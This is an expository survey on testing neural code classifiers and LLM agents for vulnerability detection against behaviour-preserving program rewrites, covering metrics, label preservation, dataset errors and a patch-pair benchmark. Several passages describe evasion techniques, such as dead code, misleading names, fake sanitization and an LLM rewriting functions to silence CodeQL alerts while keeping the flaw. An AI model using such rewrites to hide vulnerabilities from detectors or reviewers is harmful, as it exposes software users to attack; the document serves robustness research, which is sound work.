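# Evaluating the robustness of neural code classifiers on rewritten programs, with known and unknown transformations scored apart

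## Neural code classifiers and program rewrites

A neural code classifier is a neural network that takes a program's source code or compiled code and outputs a label, or a probability for each possible label. The label may be "vulnerable" or "safe", "malicious" or "benign", or the name of the programmer who wrote the code. Researchers train the network on thousands of labelled programs instead of writing rules for what makes a program, say, vulnerable. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit whatever patterns connect the code in those programs with the labels.

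Some of the regularities a neural code classifier learns have little to do with the label. A programmer can rename every variable in a program, or add a few lines that never run, without changing what the program does or removing any security flaw it had. Yet classifiers that label the original correctly often mislabel the rewritten version. Robustness here means how often correct answers stay correct after such rewrites. To measure it, an evaluator needs a set of transformations (rules for rewriting programs), a way to score the answers, and a record of which transformations appeared in the model's training.

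### From code to a label

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six detectors that share a four-step design. A tokeniser cuts the program text into tokens, short strings such as a keyword, a bracket or a piece of a name. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using a learned vocabulary and the token's position in the text. The third step is a transformer, a network whose layers each recompute every token's vector from the vectors of the other tokens. Finally, a prediction layer converts the result into a predicted probability that the function contains a security flaw.

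One of the six is CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that Feng, Guo and colleagues trained on code in six programming languages (*CodeBERT*, 2020). In a worked example from *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023), the Java statement `int x = 5;` becomes the five tokens `int`, `x`, `=`, `5` and `;`, and two marker tokens show where the whole snippet begins and ends. CodeBERT uses byte-pair encoding, as *CommitBERT* (2021) notes. This encoding builds its vocabulary from frequent character sequences and splits unfamiliar names into pieces from that vocabulary, so renaming an identifier can change the length of the token sequence as well as its content.

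CodeBERT's first round of training needs no labels. Feng and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in functions paired with their documentation and trained the model to fill them in; a further objective was to detect tokens that a generator had swapped for plausible alternatives. The finished model gives one vector per token, plus one for a marker at the front of the sequence, which serves as a summary of the whole input. To make a classifier, researchers attach a small layer to the summary vector and continue training on labelled programs, a step known as fine-tuning. For a yes-or-no label the layer can be as simple as

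$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the summary vector and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the label is "vulnerable". Nothing in this calculation runs the program. The value of $p$ depends on the tokens and their order, and on nothing else.

Some classifiers take more than plain text as input. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, reviewed 227 studies and found many that convert the code into a graph. An abstract syntax tree records how expressions and statements nest, a control flow graph records which parts can run after which, and a data flow graph traces values from where the program sets them to where it uses them. These graphs omit some surface details, such as spacing, but their nodes often keep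 variable names.

### Five tasks

Vulnerability detection has the largest literature on rewrites. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) defines it as identifying security weaknesses in a software artifact, such as source code, a compiled binary or a configuration file. Most classifiers have the narrower task of labeling a single function. In the review by Kaniewski and colleagues, 156 studies classify code as vulnerable or not, and 90 classify the type of weakness (some do both).

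Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of source code do the same thing. Binary code similarity detection is much the same task for compiled code whose source is missing, and it helps analysts find a known bug inside someone else's product. A common design turns each piece of code into a vector and compares the two vectors. The binary task is hard because compilers can turn one source function into many different instruction sequences. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, give the example of `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax`, which both set the register `rax` to zero but share almost no text.

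Malware detectors classify programs as malicious or benign, which gives attackers a motive to rewrite their programs. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) discuss such attempts as evasion attacks and cite a 2023 report that attackers can get past malware detectors based on deep learning.

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a program from its style. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, fine-tuned CodeBERT with one output per candidate author. On entries to a Google programming contest, it identified the right author 92.6% of the time among 10 candidates and 70.7% among 1,000. On closed student assignments with 690 authors, the same pipeline was right 0.2% of the time, compared with about 0.14% for random guessing. The student programs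 came from a different setting, but no programs in either set had been rewritten, so a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to transformations.

### One C function and three rewrites

The following function copies `n` bytes into a buffer that has room for 16, and returns the first of them.

```c
int first_byte(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    return buf[0];
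}
```

The function never checks `n`. If a caller passes 17, `memcpy` writes one byte past the end of `buf`, and larger values overwrite more of the neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, so the correct label is "vulnerable".

Here is the same function with its variables renamed:

```c
int first_byte(const char *a, size_t b) {
    char c[16] = {0};
    memcpy(c, a, b);
    return c[0];
}
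```

Here it is with an inserted branch that never runs:

```c
int first_byte(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    if (sizeof buf < 16) return -1;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    return buf[0];
}
```

The size of `buf` is always 16, so the condition is always false. The new line looks like a length check but protects nothing because it doesn't use `n`.

And here it is with its parameters reordered:

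```c
int first_byte(size_t n, const char *src) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    return buf[0];
}
```

This last rewrite is fair only if the arguments are also swapped in every call to the function elsewhere in the program. Risse and Böhme included close variants of all three rewrites among their eleven transformations.

In each version a caller who asks for 17 bytes still causes a write outside the buffer. The label records that fact, so it should stay. (This argument is specific to the task: an author's choice of names is evidence of who the author is, and renaming removes it.)

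A trained classifier has no such argument to rely on. Suppose that, in its training data, functions with a variable called `buf` next to a call to `memcpy` were mostly vulnerable. Training will then tend to give that pairing some weight, which helps on new code as long as other programmers also call their buffers `buf`. Renaming the variable to `c` removes that part of the evidence. If the original scores 0.62 and the renamed version scores 0.44, the label flips, though the flaw is still there. The dead branch can instead add false evidence of safety, because many safe functions contain a comparison followed by an early return. Reordering the parameters keeps every name but changes the tokens' positions, which are part of their vectors, so it can change the score too.

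Long insertions can also push relevant code out of the model's input. Yemets and Horváth kept only the first 512 tokens of each input to CodeBERT. In a vulnerability detector with that limit, a few hundred tokens of dead code near the top of a long function could move the faulty line past the cutoff, so the model's prediction could not depend on it.

Predictions are easy to flip in practice. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* using code2vec, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body. The model correctly predicted `compareTo` for a comparison method, but it predicted `getCount` after they renamed one variable from `other` to `var0`. The name `var0` was in the training vocabulary, and a GitHub search found it in more than 75,000 Java classes.

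*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) tests two models fine-tuned for vulnerability detection on the 2,732 test functions of Devign, a widely used collection of C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. Across 16 transformations that preserve behaviour, the predictions changed in 49% of cases. This figure mostly describes four of the transformations, because only those four applied to every function and some of the others applied just three times. Some of the changes also corrected a wrong prediction, so not every change is a new mistake.

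Whether a rewrite harms a model depends on what the model takes as input. Uhm and colleagues found that BinShot, a binary similarity model that uses no control flow graph, was susceptible to reordering of basic blocks (stretches of instructions with no jump in the middle). Gemini and Genius, older models that use the graph, were more robust to it. Reordering changes the sequence of blocks in the file but not the paths between them, which the graph records.

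### Scores and training terms

Evaluators divide a collection of labelled programs into a training set, used to fit the model's parameters, and a test set, held back to measure the trained model's performance. They usually also set aside a smaller validation set for choosing between versions of the model. Risse and Böhme used a split of Devign with about 21,000 functions for training and 2,700 each for validation and testing.

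To illustrate the usual scores, suppose that 40 of 100 test functions are vulnerable and a classifier flags 50 functions, 30 of them correctly.

| Score | What it measures | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all programs with the right label | (30 + 40) / 100 = 70% |
| Precision | Share of flagged programs that really are vulnerable | 30 / 50 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of vulnerable programs that the classifier flags | 30 / 40 = 75% |
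| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | about 67% |

Accuracy works reasonably well when the classes are about the same size. Risse and Böhme report accuracy for Devign, where 45.6% of the functions are vulnerable, but use F1 as the main score for VulDeePecker, where 28.7% of the samples are. A classifier that always answered "safe" would have 71.3% accuracy on VulDeePecker and zero recall. All of these scores can be computed on unmodified or rewritten programs. A stricter score gives credit only when the classifier labels the original and every rewrite correctly.

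Two common ways to use rewrites in training are data augmentation and adversarial training. Data augmentation adds rewritten copies of training programs without regard to the model's errors. For example, adding one renamed copy of each of 21,000 functions makes 42,000. (Risse and Böhme use the term more loosely, for applying a transformation to every program in a set, including a test set.) Adversarial training searches for rewrites that the current model gets wrong and trains on those. For `first_byte`, the search might try 20 replacement names for `buf`, keep the one that lowers the predicted probability of "vulnerable" the most, update the model on that version, and then search again, since the updated model will be vulnerable to different rewrites. This takes more computation because every search runs the model many times. With either method, the model is trained only on the kinds of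 rewrite that somebody chose to include, and its score on those may be a poor guide to its performance on other kinds.

### Classifiers beside agents in 2026

Agents have replaced classifiers of this kind as the strongest automatic bug finders. An agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and act on the results. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* that a classifier labels a fixed fragment, whereas an agent investigates a whole repository and checks its findings as it goes.

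*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has the model search for vulnerabilities. The model gets an isolated machine with a project's source code and a running copy, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a guess, runs the project to test it, and repeats. It then either reports no bug or provides an input that triggers one, with the steps to reproduce it. The bugs it found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

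AI agents have quickly become better at finding logic bugs. Anthropic tested agents on 21 known bugs, giving them only the unpatched source code. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one, Claude Opus 4.5 five, Claude Mythos 5 eleven and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen. The model had to submit an input on which the patched and unpatched programs gave different results, which is much harder to do by luck than correctly labeling a program "vulnerable".

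Precision is also high in practice. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 1,726 (90.8%) were real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain.

Classifiers still have the advantage of speed. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal vectors of a large language model and compared it with two agentic detectors that use the same model. The test functions come from PrimeVul, which pairs each vulnerable C or C++ function with a benign version, so guessing would score about 50%.

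| Detector, all on GLM-5.3-Flash | Accuracy | Median time per function | Cost per 1,000 functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVA (trained classifier) | 60.0% | 1.33 seconds | $1.30 |
| VulTriage (agentic) | 59.2% | 362 seconds | $13.30 |
| VulAgent (agentic) | 52.8% | 3,495 seconds | $97.80 |

The difference between REVA and VulTriage is well within the margin of error, and the agents here ran on an open-weight model without the tools and budgets that Carlini and colleagues describe. Still, a check that takes about a second can run on every function as a coding agent writes it. Lbath and Amini propose using it this way and sending suspicious functions to a slower agent. A flaw that the classifier misses may then never reach the slower agent, so the classifier's robustness still matters.

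Rewrites affect agents too. Tian and colleagues transformed JavaScript programs without changing their behavior, partly by adding code that appears to sanitize an input but leaves it unchanged. All four agents they tested then found fewer of the vulnerabilities.

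## When a rewritten program keeps its label

A test on rewritten programs is fair only if each program's label is still correct after the rewrite. Researchers usually defend their tests by calling the transformations "semantics-preserving", which means that they don't change what the program does. Whether that guarantees the same label depends on the task.

### Two definitions

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, define the first property with an equivalence test $A(x, y)$, which equals 1 if programs $x$ and $y$ behave the same and 0 otherwise. A transformation $T$ is semantics-preserving if

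$$A(x, T(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every program } x.$$

"Behave the same" usually means functional equivalence: the two programs produce the same output for every possible input.

For the second property, let $g(x)$ be the correct label of $x$. A transformation is label-preserving on a set of programs $D$ if

$$g(T(x)) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D.$$

Risse and Böhme use this second condition, with $g = 1$ for code that contains a security flaw, but call it "semantic preserving". Under their definition, a rule that changes a function's output still qualifies if it neither adds nor removes a flaw.

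A rewrite can keep a program's behaviour without keeping its vulnerability label, and the reverse is also true. Changing `return buf[0]` to `return buf[1]` in the `first_byte` function changes its output but leaves the overflow in place. Adding the line `if (n > 16) n = 16;` above the call to `memcpy` repairs the overflow without changing any defined behaviour. For every `n` up to 16, the function returns what it returned before. For larger `n`, the C standard places no requirements on the original function, so there is no defined output for the new version to differ from. An equivalence test that covers only defined behaviour would therefore accept this rewrite, so for memory errors an evaluator has to check the inputs that trigger the flaw separately. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026) prompts a language model to keep both the program's behaviour and the number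 of reported vulnerability warnings in each rewrite.

Clone detection is the easy case, because replacing one of the two programs with an equivalent one can't change the answer.

### Four hard cases

**Renaming in authorship attribution.** Renaming removes evidence of who wrote a program but doesn't change who wrote it. It can also plant false evidence. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* notes that some transformations built to disguise authors need a second file whose style they imitate. After such a rewrite, the program's style suggests someone other than its actual author. An investigator who expects disguises should score against the actual author. A test of whether a classifier relies on irrelevant features should leave out renaming, since names are relevant to authorship.

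**Moving the flaw into a helper function.** Here is `first_byte` with the copy moved out:

```c
static void fill(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n) {
    memcpy(dst, src, n);
}

int first_byte(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    fill(buf, src, n);
    return buf[0];
}
```

The program still overflows, but a detector that takes one function at a time now gets only part of the evidence. `first_byte` alone doesn't show whether `fill` limits the length, and `fill` alone is an ordinary wrapper that is safe when called correctly. Which function to label "vulnerable" is a matter of convention. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, label only the called function when a check in either place would fix the flaw, which moves the label to `fill`. They report that an earlier audit by Croft and colleagues could also count a function as vulnerable for calling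 a vulnerable one. Under that rule, `first_byte` keeps its label. One of the eleven transformations that Risse and Böhme used moves a function's code into a separate function, which is a fair test if the model receives both functions.

The difficulty extends beyond helpers. Risse and colleagues examined 151 vulnerable functions, and recognizing the vulnerability required information from outside the function in every case. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could construct a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. The correct label therefore depends on both the function and its context, and a rewrite can preserve it only if the context stays the same or changes to match.

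Inserting code that has its own flaw doesn't change a function's label if the code sits in a branch that cannot run, because no input reaches the flaw. If the code does run, it makes a safe function vulnerable, so the original label stays correct only for functions that were already vulnerable. When the label names the type of weakness, even those functions may now have two correct labels.

Deleting a comment preserves a program's behaviour and label, but it can also remove a clue to that label. The Juliet test suite, published by the US standards agency NIST, contains 64,295 C and C++ test cases covering 118 types of weakness. Each case pairs a vulnerable function named `bad()` with a repaired one named `good()`, according to *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026). Some comments mark the faulty line with the word "FLAW".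 If accuracy falls when such a comment is deleted, the drop mostly shows that the dataset leaked its answers. It is better to remove these clues from every program, including the originals, before making any comparison. Risse and Böhme did this for VulDeePecker by replacing revealing tokens, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function, with random ones.

### Why no algorithm can check every rewrite

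No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Given any program $P$, we can write one program that prints 0 and another that runs $P$, discards its output, and then prints 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly when $P$ finishes, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If the second program ends with a buffer overflow instead of printing 0, the same argument shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a flaw is reachable.

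This result rules out a universal checker, but it is still possible to prove that a particular rule is correct, such as replacing a variable's name everywhere in its scope with a name that appears nowhere else. In practice, errors often come from the implementation. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* took 39 transformations from four published code collections, applied each to Devign functions, and checked up to 20 results by hand. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did. One moved a loop variable's declaration inside the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed.

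A small mistake can make a rewrite rule incorrect. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that pairs each correct rewrite with a faulty one. For example, a correct rule negates an `if` condition and swaps the two branches, while the faulty version negates the condition but leaves the branches in place.

### What the practical checks establish

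| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | Undeclared variables, changed behaviour |
| Compiling | Names and types fit together | Changed behaviour |
| Unit tests | Same results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, often including those that trigger the flaw |
| Replaying a triggering input | The flaw is still there | Other behaviour; no use for programs labelled safe |
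| Manual review | A reader found no change | Whatever the reader missed |
| Locking the faulty lines | Those lines are the same as before | New code elsewhere may prevent the flaw |

Unit tests are the most common check and the easiest to overrate, because they mostly exercise a program's intended functions. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) point out that GitHub counts an automatically suggested fix as successful if the security alert disappears, no new alert appears and the tests still pass, even though none of this shows that the vulnerability is gone. An evaluator who relies on tests has the opposite problem, because a rewrite can pass all of them after accidentally removing the flaw.

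If an input known to trigger a flaw still triggers it after the program is rewritten, the program is still vulnerable and keeps its label. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt every transformed project, ran its own test suite, and then replayed the triggering input. No single run can show that a flaw is absent, so evaluators have weaker evidence that a safe program keeps its label.

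Manual review is limited by how much people can read. If a reviewer checks 20 random outputs of a rule and finds no error, the rule's error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Even the 16 transformations that passed the check on Devign may therefore produce some bad rewrites.

Automatically generated rules need filtering even more. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026), a language model proposed 163 transformations for Rust. Validation removed 132, and only 17 of the remaining 31 were nontrivial.

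### Locked lines in the Juliet study

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined several of these checks in *Beyond True or False*. They chose Juliet because real vulnerabilities often span many functions, which makes them hard to rewrite without disturbing the flaw. They sampled 100 programs, 20 for each of five weakness types. They first removed the giveaways: comments, suggestive function names, revealing print messages, and compiler switches such as `OMITBAD`. Two of the researchers then marked the lines that cause each flaw. These lines had to stay fixed while 26 transformations, including renaming and dead-code insertion, changed the rest.

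Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people independently judged whether it kept its original meaning. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Five programs failed, and the team revised and rechecked them.

If the line `memcpy(buf, src, n);` is locked, a renaming rule cannot change `buf`, `src` or `n` anywhere in the function, because the names would no longer match. The test therefore leaves the names closest to the flaw unchanged, and these are probably the ones a model relies on most. A locked line can also stop being dangerous. For example, a length check inserted above this call would repair the function without altering the call, so the human review has to catch such changes.

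The study tested ten prompted language models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, rather than fine-tuned classifiers. It gave credit for the answer "vulnerable" only if the model's explanation included the true cause. With this stricter scoring, the average F1 fell from 53.5 to 26.8 after the rewrites. When the prompt named the weakness type to look for, it fell from 62.0 to 47.5. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved in the second setting, and its answers showed that it had recognised the inserted transformations. The paper doesn't make clear whether the original programs in this comparison had also lost their hints about the vulnerability. If they still had them, part of the fall comes from the removal of those hints.

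### Rules that rarely apply

A correct rule may still apply to few programs. For example, a rule that turns `for` loops into `while` loops does nothing to a program without loops. For 1,000 Python programs from programming contests, Hooda and colleagues counted how often a rule produced a version that differed from the original and still passed the unit tests. They compared hand-written rules from earlier work with rules written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

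| Transformation | Hand-written rule | Generated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming variables | 989 | 760 |
| Rewriting conditions | 680 | 458 |
| Converting `for` to `while` | 621 | 706 |
| Swapping `if` and `else` branches | 241 | 218 |

The model also invented 20 new transformations, with counts from 11 to 840. A rule can miss a program by leaving it unchanged or by breaking it, and these counts don't separate the two. The hand-written renaming rule shows that nearly every program has something to rename, so most of the generated rule's 240 misses must be its own failures. The selection process may have contributed, because it rewarded versions that confused a clone detector as well as versions that were correct.

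Rules that rarely apply distort robustness scores if the evaluator computes accuracy over the whole test set, including the programs a rule left unchanged. Suppose the rule that worked on 11 programs in 1,000 turns a right answer into a wrong one on all 11. Accuracy falls by only 1.1 percentage points, and the classifier looks almost perfectly robust. If the rule that worked on 840 does the same on a tenth of those programs, accuracy falls by 8.4 points. The second rule looks far more damaging, although each rewrite by the first is ten times as likely to cause an error.

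Programs that a transformation leaves unchanged may affect published results. Risse and Böhme found that removing all comments changed accuracy by about one point or less, and they describe the models as seemingly robust to it. But functions without comments stay the same, so the small change could mean either that the models are robust or that there were few comments to remove.

The remedy is to report how many programs each rule changed, and to compare scores before and after on those programs only. Even then, the programs a rule can change are not a random sample. For instance, a rule that rewrites loops can change only functions with loops, which tend to be longer than functions without them.

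### When the original label is wrong

If a program's label is wrong, a label-preserving transformation gives the rewritten program the same wrong label. Risse and Böhme checked 100 random functions labeled vulnerable in Devign. They judged that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not, and could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each.

In a later audit for Risse and colleagues, two researchers independently reviewed another 100 such functions, with fifteen minutes for each, and found only 47 vulnerable. That is 21 points lower than in the earlier audit, a difference of about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the two audits probably applied different standards. More than half of the wrong labels in the later audit arose because Devign's security fixes were identified by searching commit messages for keywords. Most of the others belonged to functions that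 a real fix had changed only incidentally, for example to pass along a new parameter.

Risse and Böhme argue that such errors would change the absolute scores but leave relative ones, such as accuracy with and without a rewrite, comparable. There is something to this. Each function carries the same label, right or wrong, on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. If the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

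$$(1 - e)\,a + e\,(1 - a) = e + (1 - 2e)\,a,$$

so a true fall of $d$ shows up as a fall of $(1 - 2e)\,d$. Croft and colleagues found at least 20% of Devign's labels to be wrong. At exactly 20%, a true fall of 10 points would appear as 6. The direction survives and so does the ranking of models, but the size of the effect does not.

However, the assumption about unrelated errors can fail because some rewrites push a model towards one answer. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* reports that inserting code that never runs made the detector PLBART more likely to call functions vulnerable, while VulBERTa mostly kept its "safe" answers. Suppose that 75 of 100 functions labelled vulnerable really are, and that a rewrite makes the model miss 6 more of those 75 and raise 6 new false alarms among the other 25. Measured recall stays the same, although the model has become worse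 on both groups. Relative comparisons are therefore safe only if the rewrite affects correctly and incorrectly labelled functions in much the same way.

The share of programs for which the model's answer changes avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the recorded labels, but it cannot show whether a change was for the better.

### Does a rewrite have to look natural?

Renaming `buf` to `qx7_zzk` preserves the label, but no programmer would choose that name. If a classifier then fails, the cause may be its reliance on the old name or the strangeness of the new one. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for automatic program repair, uses names that a developer might plausibly choose, so that a lower score reflects weak robustness rather than odd-looking code. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) argues more generally that transformations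 should be designed to keep code natural.

Naturalness is hard to measure. Risse and Böhme used cross-entropy, the average surprise of each token $w_i$ given the token before it:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$$

They estimated the probabilities from the training code. Only the rule that gives parameters random names raised the average, which suggests that the other rules produce ordinary code. But a measure that covers only two tokens at a time misses a great deal. For example, one rule pastes code from the training set into a comment. The pasted code scores as unsurprising because of where it comes from, yet developers seldom write such comments.

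Naturalness matters a lot for accidental change because the aim is to predict how a classifier will do on code people really write. Zhu and colleagues therefore took their transformations from recurring patterns in about 2,000 real C and C++ commits, such as moving repeated cleanup code into a helper. These natural rewrites were harder than artificial ones such as renaming and dead code. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol found 63.3% of the flaws in the original projects, 49.7% after artificial rewrites, and 36.8% after natural ones.

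Rewriting a program deliberately to evade a detector can work even where ordinary refactoring does not. Cao and colleagues tested this on CodeQL, a security scanner that tracks data through a program using hand-written rules and no neural network. They had a language model rewrite functions that CodeQL had flagged. Each rewrite had to keep the function's interface and its flaw, and had to look like routine maintenance. When the model was shown the alert and given three attempts at each one, it silenced 26.2% of the alerts, but it silenced none when asked only to refactor the same functions.

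How natural an attacker's rewrite must look depends on who will read it. Someone slipping a flaw into an open-source project has to get past a reviewer, who would probably reject obvious obfuscation. A malware author usually has no reviewer and only needs the program to run, so a test of malware detectors that allowed only natural-looking rewrites would understate the threat.

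## What accuracy on unmodified code can and cannot show

According to Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, most published results on vulnerability detection with language models consist of one number per model, an accuracy or F1 over labelled functions. The functions are usually unmodified. The argument against reporting only that number goes like this:

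1. The test programs come from the same collection as the training programs.
2. In that collection, features unrelated to the label can predict it.
3. A rewrite, or a new source of programs, can break the link between those features and the label.
4. So clean accuracy sets no floor on accuracy after a rewrite.

Two classifiers can make the same prediction on every original program, and so have the same accuracy on unmodified code (clean accuracy), while one keeps all its predictions after a rewrite and the other changes every one. Clean accuracy sets an upper limit on the stricter score that counts a program only if the classifier labels the original and all its rewrites correctly. To set a lower limit on accuracy after a rewrite, an evaluator also has to measure how often predictions change. If clean accuracy is $a$ and the rewrite changes a share $c$ of the predictions, accuracy afterwards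 is at least $a - c$.

How far real classifiers fall is an empirical question, and the evidence for it is uneven.

### Training and test programs from one collection

Devign draws all its functions from two projects, so a detector can learn each project's naming habits and helper functions, which can reappear in the test set.

Some benchmarks keep the projects used for training separate from those used for testing. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used Java collections split this way, the largest with 9,000 projects for training and 300 for testing. The models were still sensitive to rewrites. On the smallest collection, code2vec changed its predicted method name for 55% of the versions with a renamed variable and for 72% of those with two independent statements swapped. But these figures overstate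 the loss of accuracy. Across the study, wrong predictions on the original programs outnumbered right ones by 2.4 to 1, so many of the changes replaced one wrong name with another.

Duplicates make the overlap worse. If a test program also appears in the training set, a classifier can label it from memory. Suppose a share $d$ of the test programs are copies, the classifier gets all of them right, and its accuracy on the rest is $a$. The measured accuracy is

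$$d + (1 - d)\,a,$$

so with 20% copies a true 60% appears as 68%. Rabin and Alipour cite a study by Miltiadis Allamanis which found that duplication had inflated the scores of almost all the code models of the time. In vulnerability datasets, Croft and colleagues found many duplicates, some with contradictory labels, as Risse and colleagues report. Duplicates also distort robustness tests. A rewritten copy no longer matches the version in the training set, so part of the fall in accuracy is only the loss of memorised answers. An evaluator should remove the copies before measuring either score.

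Another source of flattering scores is the artificial balance between classes. Nearly half of Devign's functions carry the label "vulnerable", a far higher share than in ordinary code. Take the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 75% of vulnerable functions and a third of safe ones, and change only the mix:

| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
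| 40% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| 10% | 68% | 20% | 32% |
| 1% | 67% | 2% | 4% |

Accuracy hardly changes, while the share of alarms that are correct drops from three in five to about one in 45. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that detectors trained on fairly balanced data often fail on real repositories, but they used balanced data because they knew of no widely used dataset that was large, carefully labelled and had a realistic class mix.

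### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in one dataset without being part of what makes the label correct. To test how well shortcuts can predict labels, Risse and colleagues trained simple models, including a gradient boosting classifier (a sum of many small decision trees), on word counts alone. These models scored about as well as leading detectors.

Word counts discard the order of statements, and order can decide whether a function is safe. In `first_byte`, the line `if (n > 16) return -1;` prevents the overflow only if it comes before the call to `memcpy`, but the word counts are the same either way.

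Some of these features are relevant. A function that calls `memcpy` is more likely to contain a buffer overflow than one that adds two integers, and a good reviewer would look there first. A high score from word counts shows that a model can do well on the dataset by using these clues, but it doesn't prove that neural networks use them.

Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) provide more direct evidence in *ConceptCoder*. They fine-tuned nine open language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities. They then replaced variable names in the test programs and inserted unexecuted library calls, using names and calls that had appeared only in the opposite class of the training data. F1 was between 52 and 69 on the unmodified programs, depending on the model and the dataset, and between 6 and 30 on the rewritten ones. The rewrites were meant to preserve every vulnerability, so the models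 must have been relying heavily on words that happened to occur with one label.

### How much a rewrite costs

The names in that test were chosen to mislead, and ordinary rewrites lower accuracy much less. Risse and Böhme found that accuracy on Devign fell by only 2.5 percentage points on average across six detectors and eleven transformations. Giving parameters random names lowered it by about one point or less. Someone who expects only rewrites like these could reasonably use accuracy on unmodified code to approximate accuracy on rewritten code.

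The six detectors had a mean accuracy of 65.7% on unmodified code, and a classifier that always predicted "safe" would get about 54%. Training had therefore gained the detectors only about 11 points, and rewriting the code removed more than a fifth of that gain on average. This average also gives harmless changes, such as extra white space, the same weight as damaging ones. Adding a small function and a call to it lowered one detector's accuracy by 18.1 points, and an attacker could use that transformation every time.

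Accuracy can fall as much on new programs as on rewritten ones. In an extreme case, Yemets and Horváth's authorship classifier did well on contest entries but no better than chance on student assignments. In a milder case, Rahman and colleagues trained nine models on four types of weakness. The models averaged an F1 of 66.3 on test programs with those four types and 47.8 on a broader set with 134 types. Part of that fall occurred because the broader set is harder, since the same base models averaged 55.1 on it even when they had been trained on it. The mismatch between training and test data accounts for about 7 of the 18.5 points.

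### The patch test

A classifier that labels every program vulnerable looks perfectly robust on rewrites that preserve the correct label, because its answer never changes. Risse and Böhme therefore added a test in which the correct label changes.

Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of 26,200 C functions. Half are the vulnerable functions from Devign, and the other half are the same functions after the developers' security fixes. Risse and Böhme extracted the fixed versions from the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories using the commit identifiers published with Devign. The pairs follow Devign's split, so no test function's patch appears in the training set. They trained six models on Devign and, separately, on the pairs, then tested both versions of each model on both datasets. The table gives the accuracies.

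| Model | Trained on Devign, tested on Devign | Trained on Devign, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on Devign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | 0.294 | 0.571 | 0.548 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | 0.503 | 0.607 | 0.575 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | 0.342 | 0.596 | 0.546 |
| PLBART | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.598 | 0.572 |
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | 0.414 | 0.616 | 0.546 |
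| VulBERTa | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
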